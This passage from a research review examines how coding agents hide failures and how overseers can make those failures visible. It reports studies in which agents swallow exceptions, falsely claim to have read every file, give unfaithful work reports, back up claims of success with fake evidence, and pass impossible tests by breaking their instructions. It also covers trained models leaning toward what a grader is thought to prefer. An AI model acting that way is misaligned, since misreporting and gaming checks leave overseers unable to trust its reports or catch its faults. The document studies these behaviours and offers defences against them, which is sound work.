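These numbers come from a single author, Parris, who noticed the pattern in his own company's AI-assisted projects, designed the checks around it, and built the tool that counts instances of it. He also scanned six systems from that environment and found 4,120 problems in 1,643 files, but without human-written code for comparison, this is weak evidence about agents in particular. He does not report how often the scanner is wrong, and some swallowed exceptions are harmless, such as an error while closing a connection the program no longer needs. When he had an AI model review some of the same code, it reported far fewer problems, which he takes as a failing of the reviewer.

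The controls are also imperfect. Parris did not match the files by what they do, and a program that often calls servers needs far more exception handlers than one that does arithmetic. The limit of four files per project seems to have applied only to the human files, since the AI-attributed files average seven per project. A few careless projects could therefore strongly affect the AI results. On the other hand, if some of the "human" files contain undisclosed AI-written code, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

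### A larger comparison

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human and AI versions of the same functions, which avoided the problem of files that do different jobs. They had three AI models each write new versions of 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from their descriptions and opening lines. They then ran standard code-checking programs on both the human and AI versions.

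These programs have rules about bad exception handlers. The Java one, for example, flags empty handlers and handlers that catch a generic exception type, as `except Exception` does in Python. The published tables list the five most frequent findings for each author. Empty handlers appear in none of the lists, and generic ones appear only in the list for human-written Java, with about 10,000 cases in 221,795 functions. This looks like the opposite of what Parris found.

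The lists also limit how common an unlisted finding can be, since it can't be more frequent than the fifth. In the models' Java, the fifth most frequent finding had about 7,000 cases for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, 9,000 for DeepSeek-Coder and 6,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Catching generic exceptions isn't on the models' lists, so each model did it less often than people did. But the models also wrote much less code, with Java functions averaging 7 to 9 lines compared with 14 for the human ones. Per line, any of the three models could have been better or worse than people.

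Some other findings have an indirect bearing on hidden failures:

- DeepSeek-Coder's Java printed the details of an error to the console about 14,000 times, more often than human Java did. Handlers that do this often carry on afterwards, much like Parris's function that logs a warning and returns "ok".
- Functions in C usually report errors through the value they return, and ignoring that value has the same effect as swallowing an exception. DeepSeek-Coder did this about 17,000 times. People and the other two models each had fewer than 8,000 findings in the entire category of missing or faulty checks.
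- In Python, a security scanner found 13,157 places where human code failed to check properly for unusual conditions. It found 8,214 in Qwen2.5-Coder's code, 1,539 in gpt-3.5-turbo's and 528 in DeepSeek-Coder's. A missing check is often loud, because the program crashes when the condition arises.

Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling, but they did not measure this directly. If they are right, exceptions from the models' functions would reach the calling code, so these functions would fail more loudly than the human versions.

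So the larger study neither confirms nor refutes AIRA's result. The larger study also had models write isolated functions in a single attempt, whereas the agents in AIDev contributed to real projects. An agent can typically run its code, see it crash, and add a handler to make the crash go away, but a model that never runs its code can't react to crashes this way. The larger study's models were also old, with gpt-3.5-turbo dating from 2023, and agents now use much more capable ones.

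Improta and colleagues also tried one newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They gave it 600 tasks from a set on which the earlier models had done badly. Its functions were about as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. Its code had 933 findings, against 947 for the human code, and the mix of defect types was similar. Improta and colleagues don't break these results down by rule, so the results don't show how the model handles exceptions. They do suggest that the older models' code is a poor guide to how newer models write code.

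### Whole applications and a missing column

Counts of suspicious patterns do not measure what a program's user experiences. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five popular tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The researchers used "vibe coding", describing what each program should do without reading the code. They tested the tools as of November 2025, with Claude and Cline both running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns, including poor exception handling. The agents tended to "prioritize runnable code over correctness" and repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user.

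Two of the lab's examples involve a journal application with a button that summarises the day's entry. In one, the request failed, and the code caught the error and wrote it to the browser's developer console, which most users never open. The screen went on showing "Generating…". In the other, the agent needed a key for the summarising service and made one up instead of asking for it. Every request failed, and the application showed the user a ready-made sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A user might report the stuck screen, but the ready-made summary looks like a working feature.

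DAPLab doesn't say how often each pattern occurred, and nobody built the same applications by hand for comparison. The study shows that the tools of late 2025 produced such failures in ordinary use, but not that they did so more than a hurried human programmer would. The lab overstates the contrast when it calls traditional bugs visible and vibe-coding bugs silent, since people also write code that swallows exceptions.

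Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes credit-risk models, described a small experiment in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He wrote a short Python program that tries to add 1 to each value in a column that doesn't exist in the data table. He sent the resulting error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. Changing the code can't supply the missing data, so the best response is to say that the data is missing or to write code that helps find the problem.

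GPT-4 mostly explained that the column was probably missing or added code that would report it. In nine of its ten attempts, GPT-4.1 listed the columns that did exist and suggested checking them. GPT-5 instead added 1 to the row numbers, which made the program run every time but produced a column of meaningless figures. Twiss saw a similar trend in Anthropic's Claude models, whose newer versions sometimes covered up the problem.

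Twiss's test is very small, and his instruction to leave out commentary ruled out the most natural way to report the problem. The missing column was called "index_value", so the row number (which Python's data tables call the index) was not an absurd guess. Still, GPT-4 had the same instruction and column name. The test also shows a gap in scanners like AIRA. A rule about swallowed exceptions would not flag GPT-5's answer, because it contained no exception handler.

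### Do developers notice?

If agents often hide failures, one might expect developers to complain about it. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) covers complaints of every kind and lists 87 types of problem. It draws on 230 corrections on GitHub, dated up to October 2025, in which a developer blamed AI-generated code for the problem; 299 conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to apologise for a mistake; and interviews with 20 people who program with AI.

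Inadequate error handling appeared in 12 of the corrections, one message from the conversations and none of the interviews. Some of these cases may involve missing checks rather than swallowed exceptions. By contrast, errors that stop a program from building or make it fail an automatic check made up about a quarter of all the problems.

This could mean that hidden failures are rare, but the method would miss most of them anyway. A developer can blame the AI only for a problem that someone has noticed, and ChatGPT apologises mainly when somebody objects. Obvious errors will dominate any collection gathered this way, so the study is better evidence about what annoys developers than about what agents do.

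A project's tests are also unlikely to expose a bad handler. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests missed 81% of the lines agents added inside exception-handling blocks in Python and 86% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. For simple assignments, tests missed 63% in Python and 16% in Java. Human reviewers may not catch the problem either. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review.

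### Why would an agent hide an error?

Parris thinks that training teaches models to write programs that hide failures. After a model learns from a huge amount of existing text and code, people or programs score its answers, and it becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. He argues that a crash lowers the score more than a wrong result does, because a crash is obvious and a wrong result may go unnoticed. He calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis.

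Suppose a model in training writes the invoice job, and the scorer runs it on ten sample nights, with the bank's server down on one of them. A version that stops with an error fails that night. A version that substitutes a rate of 1.0 passes all ten if the scorer checks only that a file appears, but fails that night if the scorer also checks the figures. Substituting the rate therefore scores higher under the first check and the same under the second. Stopping with an error would score higher only if the scorer required an error that night.

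Others have suspected the same thing. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, wrote on X that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely. He blamed reinforcement learning, which uses such scores, and jokingly called for a petition to improve the rewards. Twiss guessed that models learn from whether users accept their code, and that inexperienced users accept anything that runs. Both are experienced users describing what they see, and neither offered measurements of the training.

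There is some experimental evidence for one part of the hypothesis, that training makes models write what they think a scorer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that prefers code with exception handlers and fallbacks, and users who prefer code that fails fast. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then compared how often the two copies wrote handlers with fallbacks:

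gap = logit(share when the grader prefers them) − logit(share when users prefer them)

Here logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking too small. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the gap would be about 0.8. A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the users.

The team did the same for two style choices, which type of quotation marks to use and which of two ways to build a list. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against invented EU laws. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over the three features and 14 sets of coding tasks, tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other instead, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

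This shows that o3 became more inclined to follow a grader's supposed taste, possibly including in error handling, but not that real graders reward hidden failures. The researchers had to invent the grader's preference, and they chose these features because they regard them as neutral matters of style. The error handlers they measured also catch specific exceptions, which is more careful than catching every exception.

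A simpler explanation is that models copy people. In the AIRA study, 19% of the human files failed the exception-handling check, so models have many examples to copy. Copying can also make a habit more common than it is in human code. If 60% of programmers wrap a certain kind of call in a broad handler, a model that always picks the most common pattern will do it every time. Improta and colleagues did find that AI-written code was more repetitive than human code after they replaced names and fixed values with placeholders. Models may also have learned too much from tutorials, where the code often prints an error and continues because nothing depends on the program.

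Or agents may not know which errors can occur. A programmer who has worked on the invoice system for years knows that the bank's server fails about once a month and that the payments program can cope with a missing file. An agent that sees only part of the system has to guess, and a broad handler covers every possibility. This would explain why Karpathy saw models guard against very unlikely exceptions. It also fits the 44 cases Tufano and colleagues recorded in which AI-written code failed to handle an unusual input that did occur.

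Ignorance is a weaker explanation of what happens inside the handler. An agent that doesn't know what to do about an error could let it pass to the calling code, which requires no knowledge and less code than catching it and returning "ok". Ignorance also can't easily explain Twiss's result, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 knew equally little about his data. The difference between them fits an explanation based on newer training methods, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

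### An experiment to separate the explanations

Parris proposes comparing a base model, which has only learned from existing text and code, with the same model after training on human ratings. This would be a good start. If the base model hides failures just as often, the ratings are not to blame. A full test would need two further comparisons. One would repeat the later training with a changed scorer that gives crashes and wrong answers the same low score, including when nobody would normally notice that an answer is wrong. The other would give the finished agent a list of the errors that can really occur and of the code that deals with each one. The explanations predict different results:

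| Explanation | Later training, usual scorer | Later training, changed scorer | Agent receives the list of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards hiding | Hiding increases | Little or no increase | Little change |
| Models copy people | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Agents don't know which errors occur | Little change | Little change | Hiding decreases |

The changed scorer should not reward loud failures, because training on that reward could remove the habit whatever caused it. Researchers should also measure hiding by running the programs, causing failures, such as by disconnecting the bank's server, and checking whether the calling code and the overseer can detect them. This would catch cases like GPT-5's row numbers without counting harmless handlers as defects.

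The method of Højmark and colleagues could provide an easier test that needs no new scorer. Researchers could measure only the exception-handling feature and compare the trained model with a copy that believes graders prefer code that fails fast. If the copy hid failures much less often, that would suggest the trained model hid them to score well with graders.

All three explanations may be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If the agent lacks information, an overseer can tell it which errors to expect and where to send them. If the cause is the scoring, a lasting remedy has to come from the companies that train the models.

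## Do coding agents admit when they have failed?

Coding agents often do not admit when they have failed. A program can stop with a clear error message while the agent that wrote it tells the overseer that everything works. Two studies from late 2026 compared agents' final reports with records of their actions, and both found that false or misleading reports were common. Agents are more likely to admit failure when they have an accepted way to do so, although this works much better on some models than on others.

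### Claims to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review large collections of files. The five tasks were a security audit, a review of a server configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments program, a work plan for a software team and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. All the tasks were feasible, and the instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped their review. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

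The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. An AI judge then compared the agents' final reports in those runs with the list of unopened files:

- In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything.
- In 27.5%, it did not mention the gap.
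- In 19.6%, it admitted the gap.

The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, together made up 59% of the incomplete reviews by Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure, and 96% of those by GPT-5.6-luna, the worst. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was a group of 113 unread proofs.

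The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was partial and could ask for the rest.

In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the agents to share the work with subagents (additional agents that the main one starts). When a review was incomplete, the agent's report was misleading 81% of the time without subagents and 94% of the time with them, so Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not make agents more honest. But delegation did reduce the number of incomplete reviews from 342 in 600 runs to 195, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, which is still an improvement for an overseer.

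None of these figures estimates how often agents overclaim in everyday work. The researchers chose large collections with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus. It is also debatable whether failing to mention a gap is as bad as making a false claim. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 66%. However, the instructions had asked about scope, so the omission is hard to excuse.

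### Reports from real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary work instead. They randomly chose 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents in public projects, and obtained 435 usable reports, at most one per session. They checked the claims in these reports against the record of commands and results, and counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

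They separately collected 339 such claims from sessions in which the agent conceded after a user challenged it. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In the rest, it had misdescribed a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or given an unfounded technical explanation.

In one of these sessions, a user's server was reporting that tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that "this ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user objected did the agent examine the routine and find that it discarded every piece of SQL, the language of database commands, because each piece began with a comment. Here is a simplified guess at such a routine, in Python:

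```python
for piece in schema.split(";"):
    if piece.strip().startswith("--"):   # "--" starts a comment in SQL
        continue                         # nothing to run, so skip it
    database.execute(piece)
```

If a piece has a comment on its first line and the command to create a table on its second, this loop skips both. It then finishes normally without creating any tables.

The routine failed silently, but the server failed loudly, with errors that named the missing tables. The agent had made the edit it described, but it reported the result it expected as if it had confirmed it. Restarting the server once would have shown it the same errors that the user saw. Without restarting, it could have said that it had added the calls but not yet checked whether the tables now existed.

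The server's error messages kept the false report from doing much harm. If the agent had also changed the server to treat a missing table as an empty one, the user might have believed the report for weeks.

Agents can also miss a failure by filtering out the output that would reveal it. In another session, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for mistakes, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked, not whether they had errors. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

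After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. These figures cover only problems that someone noticed.

The 37% includes minor slips, such as reporting 14 items on a to-do list that contained ten, and repairs that did not work, so it is not the rate at which agents hide failures. The sessions also come from developers who chose to publish them, and these developers may not use agents in a typical way. But the collection may be missing sessions whose results the developer abandoned, and failures are probably more common in those.

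Yang and colleagues also built an AI checker that compares a report with the record before the user replies. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught only 60% when they asked it to find unfaithful claims without giving it the categories from their study.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine of the final reports on two tasks, and all nine claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer with little time should spend it checking claims of success. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through typed commands, found that agents backed up a claim of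 success with fake evidence in 26% of failed runs.

### A permitted way to stop

An overseer cannot change how a company trained its model, but can change what the agent is allowed to do when it gets stuck.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks they could not pass honestly, to test whether they would admit failure. The researchers altered the automatic tests for 349 real bug-fixing tasks so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. If the correct answer was 2, for example, an altered test might require 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that passed every test must therefore have broken these instructions. GPT-5 passed every test in 54% of the tasks, and o3 in 49%.

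The researchers then let agents flag a task for a human, which ended the run immediately. The rate of rule-breaking fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1, which had broken the rules in about half of the tasks. Performance on the original, solvable tasks declined only slightly.

The flag gave agents a way to end the task after honestly explaining a problem. Their instructions had already told them to stop, but before the flag was added, they only got a list of failed tests and another attempt after a failed submission, so the task remained unfinished even if they had explained the problem.

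These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones differ widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small programming tasks of the same kind. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never broke the rules in 240 runs, and they reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 86% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. The five models that broke the rules recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 97% of the offending runs, but they explained it clearly to the user in only 30%. Half of those explanations came from Kimi K3.

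Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction telling agents to leave a test failing if it contradicted the description, and to explain the conflict. It described reporting the conflict as "an acceptable outcome". None of the seven models broke the rules in 280 further runs. The original instructions had said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, which gave agents a reason to satisfy the faulty test. The new instruction both resolved that conflict and permitted failure, so the experiment cannot show which of the two stopped agents from breaking the rules.

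Agents can also get stuck because something around the program is broken. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interfered with repair tasks, for example by making the files that needed editing read-only. When only outside help could solve the problem, agents had seen enough to know this after about eight steps. They then made 39 more attempts on average, and in 34% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the average fell to 17.5 attempts and the share of runs reaching the limit fell to 6.7%. Attempts to get around security restrictions or weaken the tests also fell, from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%.

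The tool had drawbacks and limits. Qwen3-Coder 30B used it in only 20% of the runs where it should have. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up over a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. An AI judge found that 26% of the requests for help lacked something the recipient needed. Agents nearly always named the obstacle, but they often left out what they had already changed or tested.

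Agents may find it easier to admit that a task is impossible than to admit that they skipped part of a tedious one. OpenAI has trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete file reviews. A file review produces no error message or failed test when the agent falls short.

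### Warning, permission and enforcement

Many agents do not report a failure even when they are warned about it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied how agents handle wrong data from an API, an interface through which one program requests data or services from another. They found that 11 of 15 public research APIs silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. ChEMBL, for example, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

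For their main experiment, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked agents how many met two or three conditions. They programmed the catalogue's server to make errors such as ignoring a condition. The server always returned a normal-looking number and repeated the error if an agent asked again.

Nothing in a single reply gives such an error away, but the harness can detect it with extra requests. The harness is the ordinary code around an AI model that runs its tool calls and decides what happens to their results. For two conditions A and B, a correct server must satisfy:

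count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose the catalogue contains 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality check and 60 did not. A correct server returns counts of 90, 60 and 150, and the first two add up to the third. A server that ignores the quality condition returns 150 all three times. Since 150 + 150 is not 150, the harness can detect the error without having the true count.

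The researchers compared several ways of using this knowledge. In one, the harness attached a warning to the suspect number. In another, it gave the same warning, and the agent's instructions also told it to say that the count "cannot be determined" if it could not confirm the number. The strictest version repeated the failed request once and then removed the number from the reply. It also rejected any final answer that had not passed the check, and after two rejections it recorded that the count could not be determined. This table gives the share of wrong answers when the server was faulty:

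| What the harness does | Seven open models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns, and the agent may decline to answer | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

For the open models, a warning alone changed little. Still, the agents' stated confidence fell, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. "150, but this failed a consistency check" is more useful to an overseer than "150", so the 70.1% figure somewhat overstates how often the agents failed silently.

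Permission to decline made the biggest difference for the open models, but their rates of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%, with an average of 18.2%. Permission had almost no effect without the check. Agents given the same instructions but no warning were wrong 73.3% of the time, presumably because they had no reason to doubt the number. Only enforcement by the harness worked on every model, keeping wrong answers to 3.7% or less on each.

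Permission to decline can also make agents too cautious. When the server had no fault, the GPT-5.6 models answered 79% of the questions correctly with a warning system and permission to decline, compared with 92% when the harness did nothing. The figure fell to 20% when the researchers told these models to run the consistency check themselves, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. The figure was 98% when the harness ran the check and withheld bad numbers.

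Enforcement prevents wrong answers but rarely leads to right ones. With a faulty server, the open models answered correctly 2.4% of the time under enforcement and 16.4% without it. In nearly all other cases under enforcement, they answered that the count could not be determined. The check also misses errors that keep the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, which the researchers devised after finishing the method, it reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 24.5%.

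Loud failure therefore has to be an acceptable outcome for the agent as well as for its program. If an overseer asks only for a working invoice job, the agent has much the same reason to write "tested" in its report as to write `rate = 1.0` in its code. The overseer could tell the agent that if the bank's server does not respond during testing, it should leave the error in place and list what it could not test, and that this would be a satisfactory result. Some models will probably ignore this, as Luna often did, so the harness should check whatever claims it can. For instance, it records every command, so it can reject a claim that the tests passed if the agent never ran them.

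## What does an overseer gain from loud failure?

If a program fails loudly, an overseer who has not read its code can treat silence as evidence that it is working, and someone deals with a fault before it has done much damage. The two calculations below show how large these gains can be. Their inputs are invented, though researchers have measured similar quantities in real systems.

### When is silence good news?

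Suppose a fault strikes the invoice job in a given month with probability *p*, and the job reports a fault that has struck with probability *q*. A month then passes without a report. Either no fault struck, which has probability 1 − *p*, or one struck and the job did not report it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). These add up to 1 − *pq*, so the probability that a fault has struck despite the silence is:

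P(fault, given silence) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose the chance of a fault is 20% (*p* = 0.2). If *q* is 0.2, a silent month lowers that chance only to about 17%, so the overseer has learned little. If *q* is 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%. The formula assumes there are no false alarms, but in practice there are some, and they take up some of the overseer's time.

In *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) measured something close to *q* for OpenStack, a large program that runs cloud data centres. They planted one bug per test, drawn from the five types most common in the project's critical bug reports, and 480 of the 911 tests ended in failure. Between operations, they checked whether OpenStack had done what the user asked, such as starting a virtual machine. In 55.8% of the failures, OpenStack did not stop with an error when things first went wrong,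 and in 31.3% of those cases the user never received an error.

So *q* was about 0.44 for a prompt error and 0.83 for any error. An operator who also searched the logs for serious error messages would have found signs of about 92% of the failures, and a healthy run produced no such messages. With *p* = 0.2, the chance of a fault would be 12% if there was no prompt error, 4% if there was no error at all, and 2% if the logs also contained no serious error messages.

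These values don't carry over from one part of a system to another. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, planted 122 bugs in two OpenStack services, using fixed rules for some and language models trained on real bugs for others. In the service that runs virtual machines, 13 of the 44 failures were silent, meaning OpenStack reported success but delivered something unusable. In the storage service, 1 of the 21 failures was silent. The absence of an error from the storage service is therefore much better evidence that nothing failed, although the samples are small.

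An overseer can also be badly mistaken about *q*. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant, made up of about 40 scheduled jobs, that Wu developed with Anthropic's Claude as a coding agent. The system had hundreds of automatic checks, but because of a mismatched field name, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing its check still pass.

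### What does a hidden fault cost?

Now suppose the bank's server fails, and the invoice job can either stop or use a substitute rate. Stopping costs *c* per hour for *r* hours of repair. The substitute is wrong with probability *w*, in which case carrying on costs *h* per hour until someone notices and ends it after *d* hours. On average, stopping is cheaper if:

*c* · *r* < *w* · *h* · *d*

The table gives the expected cost of stopping or carrying on, while either telling or hiding. The figures are for *c* = $200, *r* = 3 and *h* = $500, and a job treated as if it ran around the clock.

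| What the job does | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and tells the overseer | $600 | $600 |
| Stops and hides it; someone notices after 24 hours and then repairs it | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Carries on and tells; someone ends it after 3 hours | $450 | $750 |
| Carries on and hides it; someone ends it after 240 hours | $36,000 | $60,000 |

Whether the software announces an error matters far more here than whether it stops. With *w* = 0.3, announcing the fallback saves $35,550. An announced fallback costs only $150 less than an announced stop, and stopping becomes cheaper once *w* exceeds 0.4. On these figures, an overseer who could give a coding agent only one rule should choose "report every error" over "stop on every error".

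If the announced fallback lasts as long as the repair, *d* equals *r* and the hours cancel out, so the overseer only has to compare the hourly cost of stopping, *c*, with the expected hourly harm of carrying on, *w* · *h*. A hidden fallback has no such time limit. With *w* = 0.3, its expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping once it has run for more than four hours.

### How long do silent faults last?

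The ten-day figure for the hidden fallback is realistic for at least one system. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something was broken but every automatic indicator looked healthy. The faults went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu estimates that noticing a fault took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. The system had 4,286 automatic tests, but a person reading its output discovered about 70% of the faults.

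In one incident, a program could not find a file and fell back to a mode that did no filtering. It recorded the fallback in its log, but nobody read the message for five days. In the longest incident, the operating system denied a backup job access to an external disk. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which the investigators took to mean nothing was wrong.

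These durations come from a single system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu also selected incidents that had gone unnoticed at first, so they can't show how often a typical fault stays hidden. Faults that were still hidden when the study ended are missing, and some of those may have lasted longer. Still, Wu is responsible for software that a coding agent helped write, much like the overseers this design is meant to help.

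Large companies also discover some failures late. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, reports on 19 efforts to recover lost or damaged data. In the hardest cases, people discovered slow corruption or deletion weeks to months after the faulty software's release. Gmail's engineers therefore run separate programs, most of them daily, to inspect the stored data, and expect to find inconsistencies within 24 hours.

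A similar daily check on the invoices would cut the cost of the hidden fallback from $36,000 to $3,600. That is still six times the cost of stopping, but the check works even if the invoice job never reports anything. Such checks also use computing resources, and Gmail's take up a significant portion of the service's total.

Evidence from a wider range of organisations is thinner. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 AI incidents as silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks to months later. The sample is small and includes only publicly documented incidents. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that serve language models, reports that engineers promptly investigated and fixed or mitigated the loud failures it lists, because their monitoring picked them up. It adds that silent failures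 are under-represented in bug reports because most organisations have no means of noticing them.

### What the cost comparison leaves out

The comparison treats the harm as a fixed amount per hour, but damaged data often becomes harder to repair over time. Google explains that other records copy or refer to the bad data, and later changes make an old backup harder to restore. In 7.5% of the OpenStack failures, problems persisted after Cotroneo and colleagues switched off the planted bug and started again with new virtual machines and disks. Only a full restart and a restored database fixed them. In the invoice example, a company that discovers ten days of wrong bills has to correct each one and ask some customers for more money.

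Delay also makes the cause harder to find. When an OpenStack failure spread beyond the component with the bug, the error came from a different component 68.3% of the time. An overseer who reads only the error message may investigate the wrong component.

Some harm is hard to measure, even years later. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,861 positive COVID-19 tests in England failed to reach the contact tracers because a spreadsheet ran out of rows and cut off the remaining cases. The patients received their results, but their contacts were warned late. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) compared areas that lost many records with areas that lost few, and estimated that the failure led to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths.

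*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) instead followed individual patients and their contacts. It found an average delay of three days and some extra spread outside households, but no detectable difference in hospital admissions or deaths. The study could count infections only among contacts whom patients had named, and deaths were too rare for a small difference to show. Fetzer and Graeber's method can capture wider spread, but it works only if the lost records were spread across areas by chance. The estimates of *h* for this one failure therefore range from close to zero to more than a thousand lives. An error message on the first day would probably have taken somebody an hour or two to deal with.

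Other harm cannot be undone. Bajaj cites Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Auditors treated the system's figures as the truth. Repaying the money does not reverse a conviction, so expected cost in dollars is a poor guide to a decision like this.

Finally, both calculations consider one fault at a time, but faults in agent-written software can be correlated. In Wu's system, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight scripts. Each script then skipped a new safety check without stopping, and every test still passed. If one agent writes all of a company's jobs, a recurring mistake in how it handles errors may affect many of them at once.

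Silence from several checks is also weaker evidence when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the chance of a fault is *p* = 0.2 before any checks run, and two checks each catch 80% of faults. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, and silence from both leaves about a 1% chance of a fault. If the same agent wrote both checks from the same misunderstanding, they may miss the same faults. Silence from both then leaves about a 5% chance, the same as silence from one.

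### Faults that no check detects

A program can report only the faults that some check detects. Even if an agent writes a program that never swallows an exception, *q* can be low, because many faults raise no exception. If checks detect 60% of faults and the program reports every fault they detect, *q* is 0.6. When *p* = 0.2, silence then leaves a 9% chance of a fault, which better reporting cannot reduce.

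In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) examined user-reported failures in nine widely used systems, including databases and file stores. On average, 39% of the failures in their sample were silent. In one of the 109 silent failures they studied in detail, ZooKeeper, a program that tracks the other programs in a system, was supposed to delete a program's record once that program disconnected. A program crashed but its record remained, so other programs kept trying to connect to the crashed program. ZooKeeper raised no error because it didn't check this rule while running.

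Simple checks would not have helped much. In 51% of the cases, the faulty function already contained some sanity checks, and the researchers judged that adding proper ones could have caught only about 9% of the failures. Most existing checks test a function's inputs when it starts. But in 40% of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later, for example by storing copies of a file in separate places and then moving them all to the same one. This seriously limits the kind of assertion that Shore recommends.

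MongoDB provides some evidence on the other side. Its developers leave many assertions switched on in production, and it had the lowest share of silent failures of the nine systems, at 20%. However, it differs from the other systems in many ways, so the assertions may not explain the low share. They also caused some crashes for users.

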